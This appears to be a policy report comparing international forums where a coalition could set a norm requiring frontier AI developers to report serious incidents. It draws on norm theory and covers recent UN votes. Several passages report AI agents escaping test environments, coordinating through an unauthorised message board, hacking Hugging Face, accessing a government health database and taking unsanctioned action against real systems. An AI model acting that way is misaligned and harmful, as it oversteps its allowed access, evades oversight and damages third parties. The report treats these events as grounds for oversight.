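# Entry points for setting international norms on advanced AI, and the coalitions that could use them

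## What does setting a global norm on AI involve?

International norms on advanced AI are shared expectations about how states and companies should behave when they build, sell or use the most capable AI models. Governments, standards bodies, companies and campaign groups are trying to write these expectations down at the United Nations, in groups of rich countries, in engineering committees, at summits, and in domestic laws that also apply to foreign companies. None of these has authority over all the others, so anyone who wants a particular rule has to decide where to push for it and with whom.

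In this report, a *forum* is any body or process in which people negotiate, write down or apply such expectations. An *entry point* is a forum with an upcoming decision at which a coalition could still change the content of a norm.

This report compares the forums using one sample rule, which would require frontier developers to report serious safety incidents to a public authority within a fixed time. Such an incident could be a model escaping its test environment or helping someone break into a hospital's network. Whether any government learns of it now depends a good deal on the company. Some laws already require disclosures, but according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share.

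### Norms, standards, soft law and treaties

Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, define a norm as a "standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". Because a norm concerns what is appropriate, a habit that people can drop without criticism does not count as one. A norm also need not appear in any law. Finnemore and Sikkink test whether a norm exists by looking for excuses, since people who break a norm feel they have to justify themselves and their justifications leave a record.

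AI may have at least one norm already. Leading developers have begun to restrict the release of models that exceed certain risk thresholds, and a company that ignored its own threshold would probably feel some need to explain why. Under Finnemore and Sikkink's test, that is evidence of an early norm. However, the United Nations panel notes that each developer still defines its own thresholds, with no standard method of evaluation and no outside verification.

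A *technical standard* is a detailed specification, agreed in a specialist body, of how to do or measure something. For example, ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems. Standards bodies cannot compel anyone to follow their standards, but a law, a contract or a large customer can require it.

*Soft law* means written commitments that carry no legal duty, such as declarations, codes and guidelines. One example is the 2019 recommendation on AI from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). A *treaty* creates legal duties, but only for the states that ratify it, which must then make their own companies comply. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, produced a binding framework convention on AI in 2024.

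The sample rule could take any of these forms. Engineers could standardise the report, with a severity scale and a list of fields. Governments or companies could pledge to file such reports. A treaty could oblige each party to require them, or a single jurisdiction could require them by law. So far the softer forms are more common. In *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Natorski (2025) finds that states still have the decisive role in setting agendas and negotiating, however many companies and civil society groups attend. He also finds that what states negotiate is mostly soft law.

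A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was one in 2023 but is not one now, so any rule that names frontier models needs a way to update who it covers. An American executive order of June 2026 sets up a classified process to designate "covered frontier models" (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). The EU's AI Act uses the broader term *general-purpose AI* for models that can do many tasks and that other firms can build into many products.

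In this report, a *middle power* is a state (or the EU) that hosts no frontier AI developer but has influence through its market, supply chain, region or diplomacy. The Netherlands is a good example because it is home to ASML, which dominates the world market for the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips.

### How a norm spreads

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm into three stages, which they illustrate mainly with women's suffrage and the laws of war. Different people drive each stage, and states act from different motives in each.

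In the first stage, *emergence*, someone has to push for the norm. Finnemore and Sikkink call such people norm entrepreneurs. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, came away from the battle of Solferino in 1859 determined that armies should treat medical staff and the wounded as neutrals. He helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross and promoted the idea through the first Geneva Convention. He had to argue with commanders who regarded captured doctors and supplies as spoils of war. New norms compete with existing ones, and for incident reporting the existing norm is presumably commercial secrecy.

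Entrepreneurs act mainly from conviction or empathy, while states at this stage act mainly because of pressure at home. Before 1930, for example, no country gave women the vote without a strong domestic movement demanding it. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) points to a case in AI, where civil society organisations argued for fundamental rights while the EU was forming its AI policy.

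Norm entrepreneurs also need a platform, which can be their own organisation or an existing one. An existing organisation has its own habits, and these can shape the norms it promotes. At the World Bank, many staff economists resisted norms about poverty and basic needs because they could not quantify the costs and benefits. The sample rule would probably turn out rather differently at a telecommunications agency, a human rights body and a group of finance ministries.

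A norm must usually also enter the rules of an international organisation before it spreads widely. That step settles what counts as a violation, which for the sample rule means deciding what makes an incident "serious". The step is not strictly necessary, since women's suffrage spread widely before any worldwide body had written it into its rules.

The next stage is the *cascade*. Once a critical mass of states has adopted the norm, others follow quickly, often without a domestic movement demanding it. Finnemore and Sikkink attribute this to something like peer pressure, which works through three motives. Governments want legitimacy, partly because citizens judge them by comparison with other countries. They also want to show that they belong, and their leaders want the esteem of others and their own self-esteem. States that already hold the norm use praise and censure to appeal to these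 motives, sometimes backed by sanctions or material rewards.

In the last stage, *internalisation*, people stop arguing about the norm and follow it more or less automatically, in large part because of professional training and bureaucratic routine. Under the sample rule, a safety engineer at this stage would file the report as a normal part of the job.

A norm may not get this far, and Finnemore and Sikkink say that many never reach the tipping point. Later scholars have also doubted that the last stage is as settled as it sounds. *Norm internalisation revisited* (2019) treats even the best-established norms as inherently open to contest. Duck of Minerva's *death to norms* (2012) describes Ryder McKeown's argument that there is also a process of "norm regress", which he illustrates with American revisionism about the ban on torture. A coalition that wins a reporting rule may therefore have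 to keep defending it.

Finnemore and Sikkink collect several hypotheses from other researchers about why some norms spread more easily than others. Norms may do better when they are clear and specific, or when they resemble a norm that people already accept. Rules against bodily harm to innocent people may do especially well when the chain from cause to harm is short. The sample rule is specific, with a named duty and a deadline, and the United Nations panel observes that incident databases are established practice in other high-consequence industries. But the chain from an unfiled report to an injured person is long and hard to show in pictures.

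### The one-third threshold

According to Finnemore and Sikkink, a norm rarely reaches the critical mass of states needed for tipping before about a third of all states have adopted it. By 1930, more than eighty years after the Seneca Falls convention of 1848, twenty states had accepted women's suffrage, roughly a third of those then existing. Some 48 more countries joined them in the following twenty years.

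They offer this as a tentative hypothesis, and it should be treated as one. They say nobody has a theory of why tipping occurs or a way to predict when it will. They illustrate the threshold with norms that did cascade, so their examples don't show how many others reached a third of the world and stalled. They also claim only that cascades seldom start earlier, so a coalition that signs up a third of the world may not get one.

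A third of the UN's 193 members is now about 64 states. The United Nations panel cites a 2025 count by the UN's trade and development body, in which 118 countries, most of them in the global South, took no part in the major discussions of AI governance. A third of all members would have meant nearly all of the roughly 75 countries that did take part. In July 2026, however, all 193 members had a seat at a UN dialogue on AI in Geneva.

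### Why a count of states can mislead

A deeper problem with applying the threshold to AI is that a country can adopt a duty on frontier developers without its laws covering any such developer. Women's suffrage took effect in each country that adopted it, whatever its neighbours did. Sixty-four states could enact the sample rule, but if none of them had a frontier developer and their laws did not reach companies abroad, no reports would be filed.

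Finnemore and Sikkink argue that some states are "critical", meaning that a norm cannot properly achieve its purpose without them. A country that neither made nor used landmines, for example, was not critical to banning them. A state can also be critical because of its moral standing. Finnemore and Sikkink do not require every critical state to agree, but very few states are critical to a norm about frontier AI in the first sense.

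The UN panel's figures show how few. In 2025 the United States hosted about 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI supercomputers. China hosted about 15%, and the rest of the world shared the remaining 10%. (An AI supercomputer is a large cluster of specialised chips on one site, of the kind that developers use to train models.)

These percentages, from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), are less certain than they look. The data stop in March 2025 and, because many owners publish little, cover an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Pilz and colleagues believe the overall distribution is broadly representative, but they warn that country shares could change dramatically. A machine's location also doesn't show who uses it, since customers elsewhere can rent many of these machines over the internet.

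Of the notable AI models released in 2025, the United Nations panel attributes 59 to institutions in the United States, 35 to China and 13 to everyone else. China's share of the models is about a third, more than double its share of computing power, so the size of the US lead depends on the measure. On both measures, the two countries together have close to nine-tenths of the total.

In those countries, companies build advanced AI. Private firms produced 91% of the notable models of 2025, and the panel concludes that many decisions about safeguards, access and release happen inside these firms. According to Epoch AI's *hyperscalers control most compute*, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) also owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

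The owners and the developers only partly overlap. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud providers. Yet by Epoch's median estimate, OpenAI used the most computing power of five leading American developers, equivalent to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips in December 2025. A rule for data centre owners would therefore apply to a different set of companies from a rule for developers, such as the sample rule.

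That rule requires a handful of firms to change their behaviour. A one-third threshold means little in a group that small, because every firm that stays out leaves a large gap in the reporting. Campaigners can approach firms directly, as in the environmental campaign against McDonald's sandwich boxes that Finnemore and Sikkink mention, but only governments can turn a firm's promise into a legal duty. A long list of supporting states is reasonable evidence of diplomatic pressure, but poor evidence that any developer will report.

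### The main forums

States have taken up AI in existing organisations and created new ones for it. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) describes most of the older forums below; Tanner and colleagues cover those that met or grew in the summer of 2026.

| Forum | Who belongs | What it can produce | Does the result bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | 193 states | Resolutions, compacts, new UN bodies | No |
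| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | 193 states; companies, academics and civil society attend | Debate and a co-chairs' summary | No |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | Reports and briefs without policy recommendations | No |
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | Nearly all states, plus companies | Technical standards; a yearly AI summit | No, unless a law or contract requires them |
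| UNESCO | Nearly all states | Recommendations, including one on AI ethics | No |
| ISO and IEC | National standards bodies | Technical standards | No, unless a law or contract requires them |
| OECD | Mostly high-income democracies | Recommendations; an incident database | No |
| G7 | Seven advanced economies and the EU | Declarations and codes of conduct | No |
| Council of Europe | 46 European states; others may join its AI convention | Treaties | Yes, for states that ratify |
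| European Union | 27 states | Laws, including the AI Act | Yes, for companies selling in the EU |
| AI summits since Bletchley (2023) | Invited states and companies | Declarations and pledges | No |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Government testing bodies | Joint tests and shared methods | No |
| Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) | 21 Pacific Rim economies | Ministerial statements and initiatives | No |
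| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 signatories to its founding agreement (July 2026) | Cooperation between members on innovation | No binding rules as of August 2026 |
| Pax Silica | The United States and partners, 24 signatories in all | Declarations and supply-chain projects | No |

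## How can one tell whether a forum is a real opening?

Nearly every forum in the table could put out a text that mentions incident reporting. Far fewer could produce a duty that a frontier developer would have to follow. Six questions help to tell them apart:

1. Does the forum's mandate cover the most advanced models?
2. Who decides, and by what voting rule?
3. Are those who would have to comply present?
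4. Does the output connect to something that binds, such as a law, a government's purchasing rules or a condition for selling in a market?
5. Is a decision with a date still open?
6. Who can block it?

This test is the report's own synthesis, and nobody has checked it against a set of past negotiations. It draws on research into policy windows and overlapping institutions, a framework for mapping AI governance, and a Chatham House study of how crises change international rules. The test does not produce a score, because one bad answer can outweigh five good ones.

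### Forum shopping

A coalition can choose among forums because they overlap. *The Politics of International Regime Complexity*, by Alter and Meunier, describes how international agreements come to cover the same ground as they multiply, their obligations can conflict, and people become unsure which applies. Since no AI forum ranks above the rest, those who lose in one can reopen the matter in another.

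*Forum shopping* means picking the venue most likely to give the result one wants. Much of the research on it concerns trade. *Overlapping Institutions in Trade Policy* (Davis 2009) argues that governments and lobby groups on both sides of a negotiation try to choose the set of rules that favours them. *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade* (Busch 2007) adds that a government with a complaint, which can often take it to the World Trade Organization or file it under a regional agreement, considers both where it can win and where the ruling will be useful later. Some governments want a precedent that covers all their trading partners, some want one that covers only a few, and others want none.

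Something similar could happen with the sample rule. A government might want incident reports from foreign AI developers but worry that a worldwide duty would later spread to its own software firms, and so prefer a small agreement to a UN text. Opponents can also shop for forums. A developer that dislikes a legal duty can back a voluntary reporting template in another forum, then tell legislators that the problem is being handled. States that dislike every existing forum can found a new one, which is a fairly credible sign that they are serious because it is expensive.

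A trade ruling usually has consequences for the loser, but most AI forums produce texts that nobody has to follow. A coalition can therefore choose its forum well, win there, and still get no reports.

### Mandate, votes and attendance

In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Britain reorganised its response to cyber emergencies afterwards, but little changed internationally. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a study from the London policy institute Chatham House, attributes the lack of international change to the fact that no institution had jurisdiction or a prepared mechanism.

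With AI, the problem is more often that a mandate covers the wrong companies. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules of twenty middle powers, including the EU. Four in five of the public bodies it mapped had mandates older than general-purpose AI. Any duties these middle powers impose fall mostly on firms that buy or deploy AI, because existing regulators already supervised those firms. A banking supervisor can demand a report from a bank whose AI system failed, but it probably has no authority over the company that trained the model.

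A coalition has some choice of forum, because an incident can be described in more than one way. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) gives the example of tobacco, which governments have treated both as a source of jobs and tax revenue and as a public health epidemic. A model that escapes its test environment could be described as a cybersecurity problem or a product safety problem, and each description brings in different forums.

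The voting rule decides how many governments a coalition has to win over. Under consensus every member has a veto, and Wilkinson and colleagues warn that the UN's consensus process may reduce any AI text to the lowest common denominator. Majority voting, which the EU uses to pass laws, prevents a single objector from blocking a decision. But in a body without legal force, the outvoted states can ignore the result. It also helps to know who writes the first draft. Cairney and Zahariadis point out that policymakers have little time and rely on a few sources. Many delegates will therefore presumably work from the draft they are given.

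Developers should be present partly because, as Wilkinson and colleagues note, they hold most of the information about how AI systems fail. Without them, a committee might set a 24-hour deadline that starts at a moment no engineer could identify. But developers who are present can also weaken the rule. A government with legal authority over the developers can partly stand in for them, which is probably better when the government and the developers cannot agree.

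### The connection to something that binds

Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) counts policy adoption as successful when decision-makers select an idea and formally adopt it as public policy. That is a reasonable test for a national law, but an international text usually needs another step before anyone has to obey it.

In AI that step is often missing. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law, and that no jurisdiction in their sample outside the EU imposed a binding evaluation duty on a model developer. Almost every evaluation body they examined lacked the power to act on its findings. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, a forum post, scores 21 governance instruments against eight areas of risk. The instrument did not address the risk in 58% of the pairings, and it contained both substantive provisions and enforcement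 in only 2%. The post's scoring is rough, and Schwab and colleagues' count gives minor and major provisions equal weight, but binding rules are the exception in both studies.

Partnership on AI's *Decoding AI Governance*, which that non-profit published jointly with Microsoft, offers a way to trace the missing connections. It has three parts:

- The *Stack* sorts governance instruments by how abstract they are. Declarations of shared values sit at the top, legislation in the middle and detailed technical standards at the bottom.
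- The *Map* plots the same instruments against topics such as transparency, so that gaps show up. A topic may have plenty of laws and hardly any standards, for example.
- *Anchors and Hooks* describes the links. An anchor is an instrument that provides a foundation for others, and a hook is one that builds from an anchor into another topic or another layer of the Stack.

The framework assumes that rules can stay coherent if they connect well, even if countries never adopt the same ones. The think tanks Brookings and CEPS discussed the framework with officials and experts in April 2026. Tanner, Belle and colleagues (2026), in *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape*, report that the Stack grew from eight layers to fifteen between 2020 and 2025. Their main example of a link is the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative. It serves as an anchor for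 other instruments on identifying and managing risk, and as a hook when someone connects it to the transparency obligations in the EU's AI Act.

Participants in the dialogue liked the approach but warned of "anchor inflation", in which so many texts count as foundations that the label stops being useful. They also noted that an institution's official function may differ from what it does in practice, and asked that the maps be kept up to date. Several of their suggestions would directly help the sample rule, especially a shared vocabulary for incidents that separates near misses from failures.

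For a coalition, the main weakness of a hook, or a reference from one document to another, is that it need not bind anyone. A declaration can refer to a code, which refers to a standard, which refers back to the declaration. The coalition has to follow the chain until it reaches somebody who can impose a fine, refuse a contract or close a market. The EU has long linked technical standards for products to law. Legislation sets the requirements, and the standards show how to meet them.

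### Policy windows and dated decisions

The question about dates comes from political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 theory of *policy windows*. As Cairney and Zahariadis explain it, policymaking consists of three largely independent streams. In the problem stream, attention jumps to an issue, often after a shocking event. In the policy stream, specialists slowly work out solutions. In the politics stream, a new government or a shift in public mood gives decision-makers a motive to act. Major change requires all three to come together, and most windows close before anyone uses them.

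Attention shifts much faster than rules can be drafted. A proposal needs a long period of "softening", while people test whether it would work, what it would cost and whether politicians might accept it. The solution therefore often has to exist before the problem becomes urgent. Kingdon writes that "advocates lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". Cairney and Zahariadis add that attention to a problem may last only if policymakers know that a solution already exists. So a finished draft of the sample rule would be worth having even when no government wanted it.

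The Commons Library, an online collection for campaigners, lists the reasons a window can close in Kingdon's account: the problem seems fixed, the crisis passes, a key official leaves, or no single alternative emerges. The last is a danger when several groups are promoting rival reporting schemes.

Some openings come on a known date, such as a scheduled vote or a legally required review. These are easier to use because a coalition can work backwards from the deadline. A meeting date alone does not make a forum a real opening. The UN's Global Dialogue, for example, has a timetable but no vote on a rule.

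Kingdon studied the American federal government, and his theory may not apply elsewhere as well as its popularity suggests. Cairney and Zahariadis cite a count of 311 studies that applied it between 2000 and 2014, in at least 65 countries, but they ask whether it can become more than a flexible metaphor. It is also easier to recognise a window after a law has passed. A date is only part of what Kingdon meant by a window, but one can check it in advance.

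### Does it take a crisis?

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that regularly scheduled meetings will achieve much. They argue that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry through international agreements, and that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). International institutions also lack the power to enforce anything. They conclude that rapid progress "may only become politically feasible" when the harm from inaction becomes too great, as it might after an AI crisis.

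Schwab and colleagues summarise this as the view that meaningful coordination becomes feasible only after a cross-border crisis, and only where existing institutions can support it. The original is more cautious, since Wilkinson and colleagues accept that limited coordination is possible now in narrow domains. Incident reporting may well be one of these domains.

A crisis helps, on their account, because it focuses attention and temporarily lets officials get past people who would normally say no. Whether good rules follow depends on four things: whether people see the event as a shared threat, someone has legitimate authority to act, institutions exist to carry out the decisions, and the main players' incentives line up.

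History supports the claim about institutions fairly well. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments built the Financial Stability Board out of an existing forum. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, they negotiated nuclear safety conventions through the existing International Atomic Energy Agency. COVID-19 fits less neatly, because the World Health Organization had a mandate and declared an emergency in January 2020, but it had no means of enforcement and governments largely went their own way. An existing institution is evidently not enough if its decisions carry no binding duty.

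The evidence that a crisis is *necessary* is weaker. The Chatham House paper's three main case studies are all crises, so they cannot show how often governments reach agreement without one. Two of its other examples suggest that a crisis is not always needed. American officials had a full draft for phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases, years before governments adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016, and no sudden disaster forced the decision. A UN expert group had also drawn up norms for state behaviour in cyberspace by 2015, two years before the WannaCry attack, which then helped to clarify what was off limits.

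Both examples show that agreement is possible without a crisis, but it seems to need even more groundwork. The cyber norms are voluntary, and they did not prevent WannaCry, which investigators later attributed to a group linked to North Korea. The Kigali Amendment is binding, but its supporters could add it to an ozone treaty that already had members, meetings and an amendment procedure, whereas frontier AI has no such treaty.

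In practice, both views lead to much the same preparation. Wilkinson and colleagues want "off-the-shelf" agreements, with the main obligations settled in advance and separate modules to suit the event. For the sample rule, that means agreeing beforehand on what counts as serious and who receives the report. States that wait for an AI crisis and arrive unprepared could also have little say in the rules that follow, just as lower-income countries had little say in the financial rules that followed 2008.

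### Who can block it

A *blocking actor* is a state or company whose refusal would stop a norm from being adopted or having effect. Some blocking actors have a vote in the forum. Others sit outside it and can threaten tariffs, withdraw a product or not comply, so a list of members will not include all of them.

Whether a forum is a real opening also depends on the proposed rule. Kerry and colleagues argue that no broad consensus on military AI is possible unless the United States and China agree first. Incident reporting requires less, because the Chinese objection that Wilkinson and colleagues describe concerns access to model weights, and a developer can report an incident without handing over any weights. China might still refuse for other reasons, but a coalition should ask what each opponent objects to before concluding that it won't agree.

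### The test on an invented forum

Before a coalition can put the sample rule to a forum, it has to settle the definitions, the receiving authority and the deadline. Existing laws already differ on the definitions. A comparison by Gomez and colleagues, cited by Schwab and colleagues, found that California's 2025 law on frontier AI and the EU's AI Act use different categories of harm. It also identified gaps, such as no duty to report near misses and no way to add up related incidents that are individually too small to report.

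The definitions would matter immediately. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed nineteen events, across ten test runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people. A developer with similar results would probably have to report all of them under a rule that covers near misses, but might report none under a rule that requires serious harm.

Suppose forty governments have founded an International AI Incident Council, and a coalition wants it to adopt the sample rule with a 72-hour deadline.

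| Question | The invented council |
|---|---|
| Mandate | Its charter names frontier models and incident reporting |
| Decision | Forty governments vote; two-thirds must agree |
| Those who must comply | The leading developers attend and comment on drafts |
| Binding connection | None: no law, purchasing rule or market condition refers to its recommendations |
| Dated decision | A vote on reporting in nine months, with the draft still open |
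| Who can block | No single member; fourteen would have to vote against |

On five of the six questions this looks like an excellent opening, and the coalition wins the vote. A few months later, a developer discovers that one of its models has left a test environment and copied files from a hospital. Its lawyers find that no authority can legally demand a report and no customer's contract mentions one. The company may still file, since it might otherwise have to explain its silence later. But it has the most reason to hide the worst incidents, so voluntary reports would tend to leave out the incidents the rule was meant to cover.

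The easy vote was itself a warning. Nobody tried to block the rule, perhaps because it would cost nobody anything.

Suppose next that ten of the members require their ministries to buy AI only from developers that follow the council's reporting rule. The council's text stays the same, but a developer that doesn't report now risks losing contracts. The other answers change as well, because developers that raised no objection before now have a reason to lobby against the rule, and their home governments may threaten retaliation. A coalition that finds a binding connection should therefore ask again who can block it. The ten governments' ability to resist this pressure would depend largely on how much they buy.

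A forum with a much weaker mandate might do better. For example, a committee that has never discussed frontier AI might write the standard software contract for those same ten governments and be due to revise it next June. If the coalition can get an incident-reporting clause into that revision, every developer that signs the contract will have a legal duty to report incidents.

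## What can the United Nations deliver?

Every government can raise frontier AI at the United Nations, but almost nothing the UN adopts imposes a duty on developers. Most of its work on AI now runs through two bodies, a yearly meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a group of experts called the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), usually called resolution 79/325, created both in August 2025 and restricts them to non-military AI.

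### The Scientific Panel

The Panel's 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends candidates after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints the members. The first call drew more than 2,600 candidates, according to a UN release carried by IT-Online. At most two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, UN employees cannot serve, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing country. The first co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

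The Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by a large majority. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against, as the Associated Press reported in *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026).

The Panel's job is to synthesise existing research in one summary report a year, with shorter thematic briefs when it sees a need. The report has to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel can describe how incident reporting works in aviation but cannot recommend that governments require it of AI developers. It also has no power to demand information from a company. In its preliminary report, published about a week before the Geneva meeting, the Panel warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with capabilities.

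For incident reporting, the briefs may prove more useful than the annual report. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, recounts a September 2026 brief in which the Panel described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of their testing environments in July. The agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The sample rule is meant for events like this. But the brief appeared about two months afterwards, and the Panel presumably had to rely on what others had already disclosed.

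### The Geneva session

The Global Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. Under the resolution it is a platform to "discuss international cooperation" and share lessons, and it has no power to adopt rules. The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each session, again one from a developed and one from a developing country. The co-chairs choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards. The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, ran the first session on 6–7 July 2026.

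Attendance was high. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. (Other counts are higher.)

Before the session, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, or helping countries acquire the skills, computing power and institutions to use and govern AI. Most other groups put safety first. More than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, according to the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, and civil society sent more than any other group. This suggests that concern about safety extends beyond the West, although the priorities were ranked by type of organisation and not by region.

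This is awkward for the sample rule because the groups most interested in safety can speak at the Dialogue, but only governments will negotiate its outcome.

The speeches in Geneva followed the same pattern. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew and two co-authors looked for common ground in the statements. They thought the Dialogue could deliver commitments on only one recurring theme, access to the technology. They found no common ground on human rights or safety. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred explicitly to human rights law, while the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. On safety, many speakers called for some coordination of regulation, but the statements said very little about which forum should keep AI development from becoming a risk to peace or security.

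Secretary-General António Guterres did ask for more. A speaker at a later session, in an automatic United Nations transcript, recalled his call for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them. Incident reporting would fit well under that heading. However, the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where the co-chairs saw views converging, and it is not among them:

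- AI has great promise for development, provided that countries weigh the risks and build capacity.
- Divides in computing power, data and skills persist, and closing them needs investment and cooperation.
- Governments must protect human rights, and children in particular, throughout the life of an AI system.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to convene.

By contrast, leaders at the G7 summit that summer discussed incident sharing, as Tanner and colleagues report. Seven governments with fairly similar interests can reach that level of detail much sooner than 163 delegations.

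### The November vote

In late November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and financial questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance. The vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which follows the UN's press release. Russian outlets reported 42 abstentions. The draft goes to the full Assembly in December, where the result is unlikely to be very different because the same 193 states sit in both bodies.

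UN members had agreed on AI quite easily until then. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence* reports that in 2024 the Assembly adopted one resolution led by the United States and another led by China, both by consensus. Resolution 79/325 also passed by consensus.

The Russian text does not look very provocative in outline. *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), from the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ, reports that its stated purpose was to review the first year of the Panel and the Dialogue and to confirm support for them. The text affirms a central coordinating role for the UN in the global discussion of AI and stresses technology transfer, digital sovereignty, linguistic diversity and closing the digital divide. *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), from the newspaper Коммерсантъ, adds that the draft has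 13 paragraphs, one of them on respect for human rights, and leaves out military uses. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it.

Few of the objections that governments gave were about those aims:

| State or group | Position | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | The draft favoured particular technologies and approaches |
| European Union (Ireland speaking) | Against | It departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN digital process before substantive talks |
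| United Kingdom | Against | The vote showed that the text lacked consensus |
| Canada, Australia and New Zealand | Against | Mainly procedural |
| Mexico | For | But states should respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the two bodies |
| Zambia | Abstained | No secured funds for poorer countries to take part meaningfully in the second Dialogue |
| Russia | For | The draft created no duplicate process |

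Resolution 79/325 helps explain the procedural complaint. Under it, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue are to consult governments, agree "common understandings" on priorities, and feed these into a 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation from 2024. A majority vote in an economic committee, about five months before the second Dialogue, could settle some of those priorities early and without the agreement of the outvoted states. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, acknowledged that critics had also accused the drafters of quoting selectively from the co-chairs' summary. The co-chairs had written that summary themselves, so putting parts of it into a resolution would give those parts a status that governments had not agreed to.

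Chumakov said instead that some states did not want a text that gave priority to helping developing countries or expressed concern about a few companies and states controlling the technology. He may be partly right, since an objection to procedure lets a government vote against a text without saying that it opposes technology transfer. Many European governments would probably also hesitate to support almost any Russian draft during the war in Ukraine.

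Still, Mexico raised a version of the procedural worry while voting in favour, which suggests that the worry was genuine. The consultations for the second Dialogue will be a better test. If the same governments resist similar language there, where nobody can object to the venue, their real objection was to the content.

The American vote is less informative than it looks, because the United States votes against many texts in this committee. At the same meeting, it was one of only three states to oppose a text on trade and development, which 134 supported. The AI vote was unusual because 56 other states, including most American allies, voted with the United States.

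Seventy-nine states are about 41% of the UN's membership, more than the third that Finnemore and Sikkink associate with a norm's tipping point. For a rule about frontier developers, though, the 57 matter more. They include the United States, where leading developers are based, and the members of the EU, the only large market that already has a binding law on general-purpose AI. A coalition could probably win a UN majority for a strongly worded resolution on incident reporting, but passing it over these states' objections would lose the support of the governments best able to make companies file reports.

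### The Security Council and the next Secretary-General

The Security Council can adopt decisions that every member state must carry out. In 2004 it used this power in resolution 1540 to oblige all states to pass laws against armed groups and other non-state actors acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. In principle, it could also oblige states to require incident reports from AI developers.

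On 23 September 2026 the Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France held the presidency and sent its foreign minister to chair. France argued that AI makes dangerous expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, which would bring the technology within the Council's remit. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

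Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China, which is building an AI organisation of its own, took the opposite position. Both countries hold vetoes, as do Russia, France and Britain, so a binding decision is out of reach unless the United States changes its position. The meeting would still help if a serious accident led the permanent members to want the same thing for a few weeks, because they would not have to begin by arguing about whether AI is a matter for the Council. That same September, the United States and China also made a narrow deal on AI incidents, but they did so outside the UN.

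Days before the Assembly's session, Guterres named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, but he leaves office on 31 December 2026. His successor will decide how much staff support the Panel and the Dialogue get within existing budgets, and will probably oversee the choice of the next 40 Panel members around the start of 2029. The new Secretary-General may well be more cautious in addressing AI, because the Security Council has to recommend a candidate before the Assembly can appoint one, and every serious contender therefore needs to avoid an American veto.

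### Does the UN only talk?

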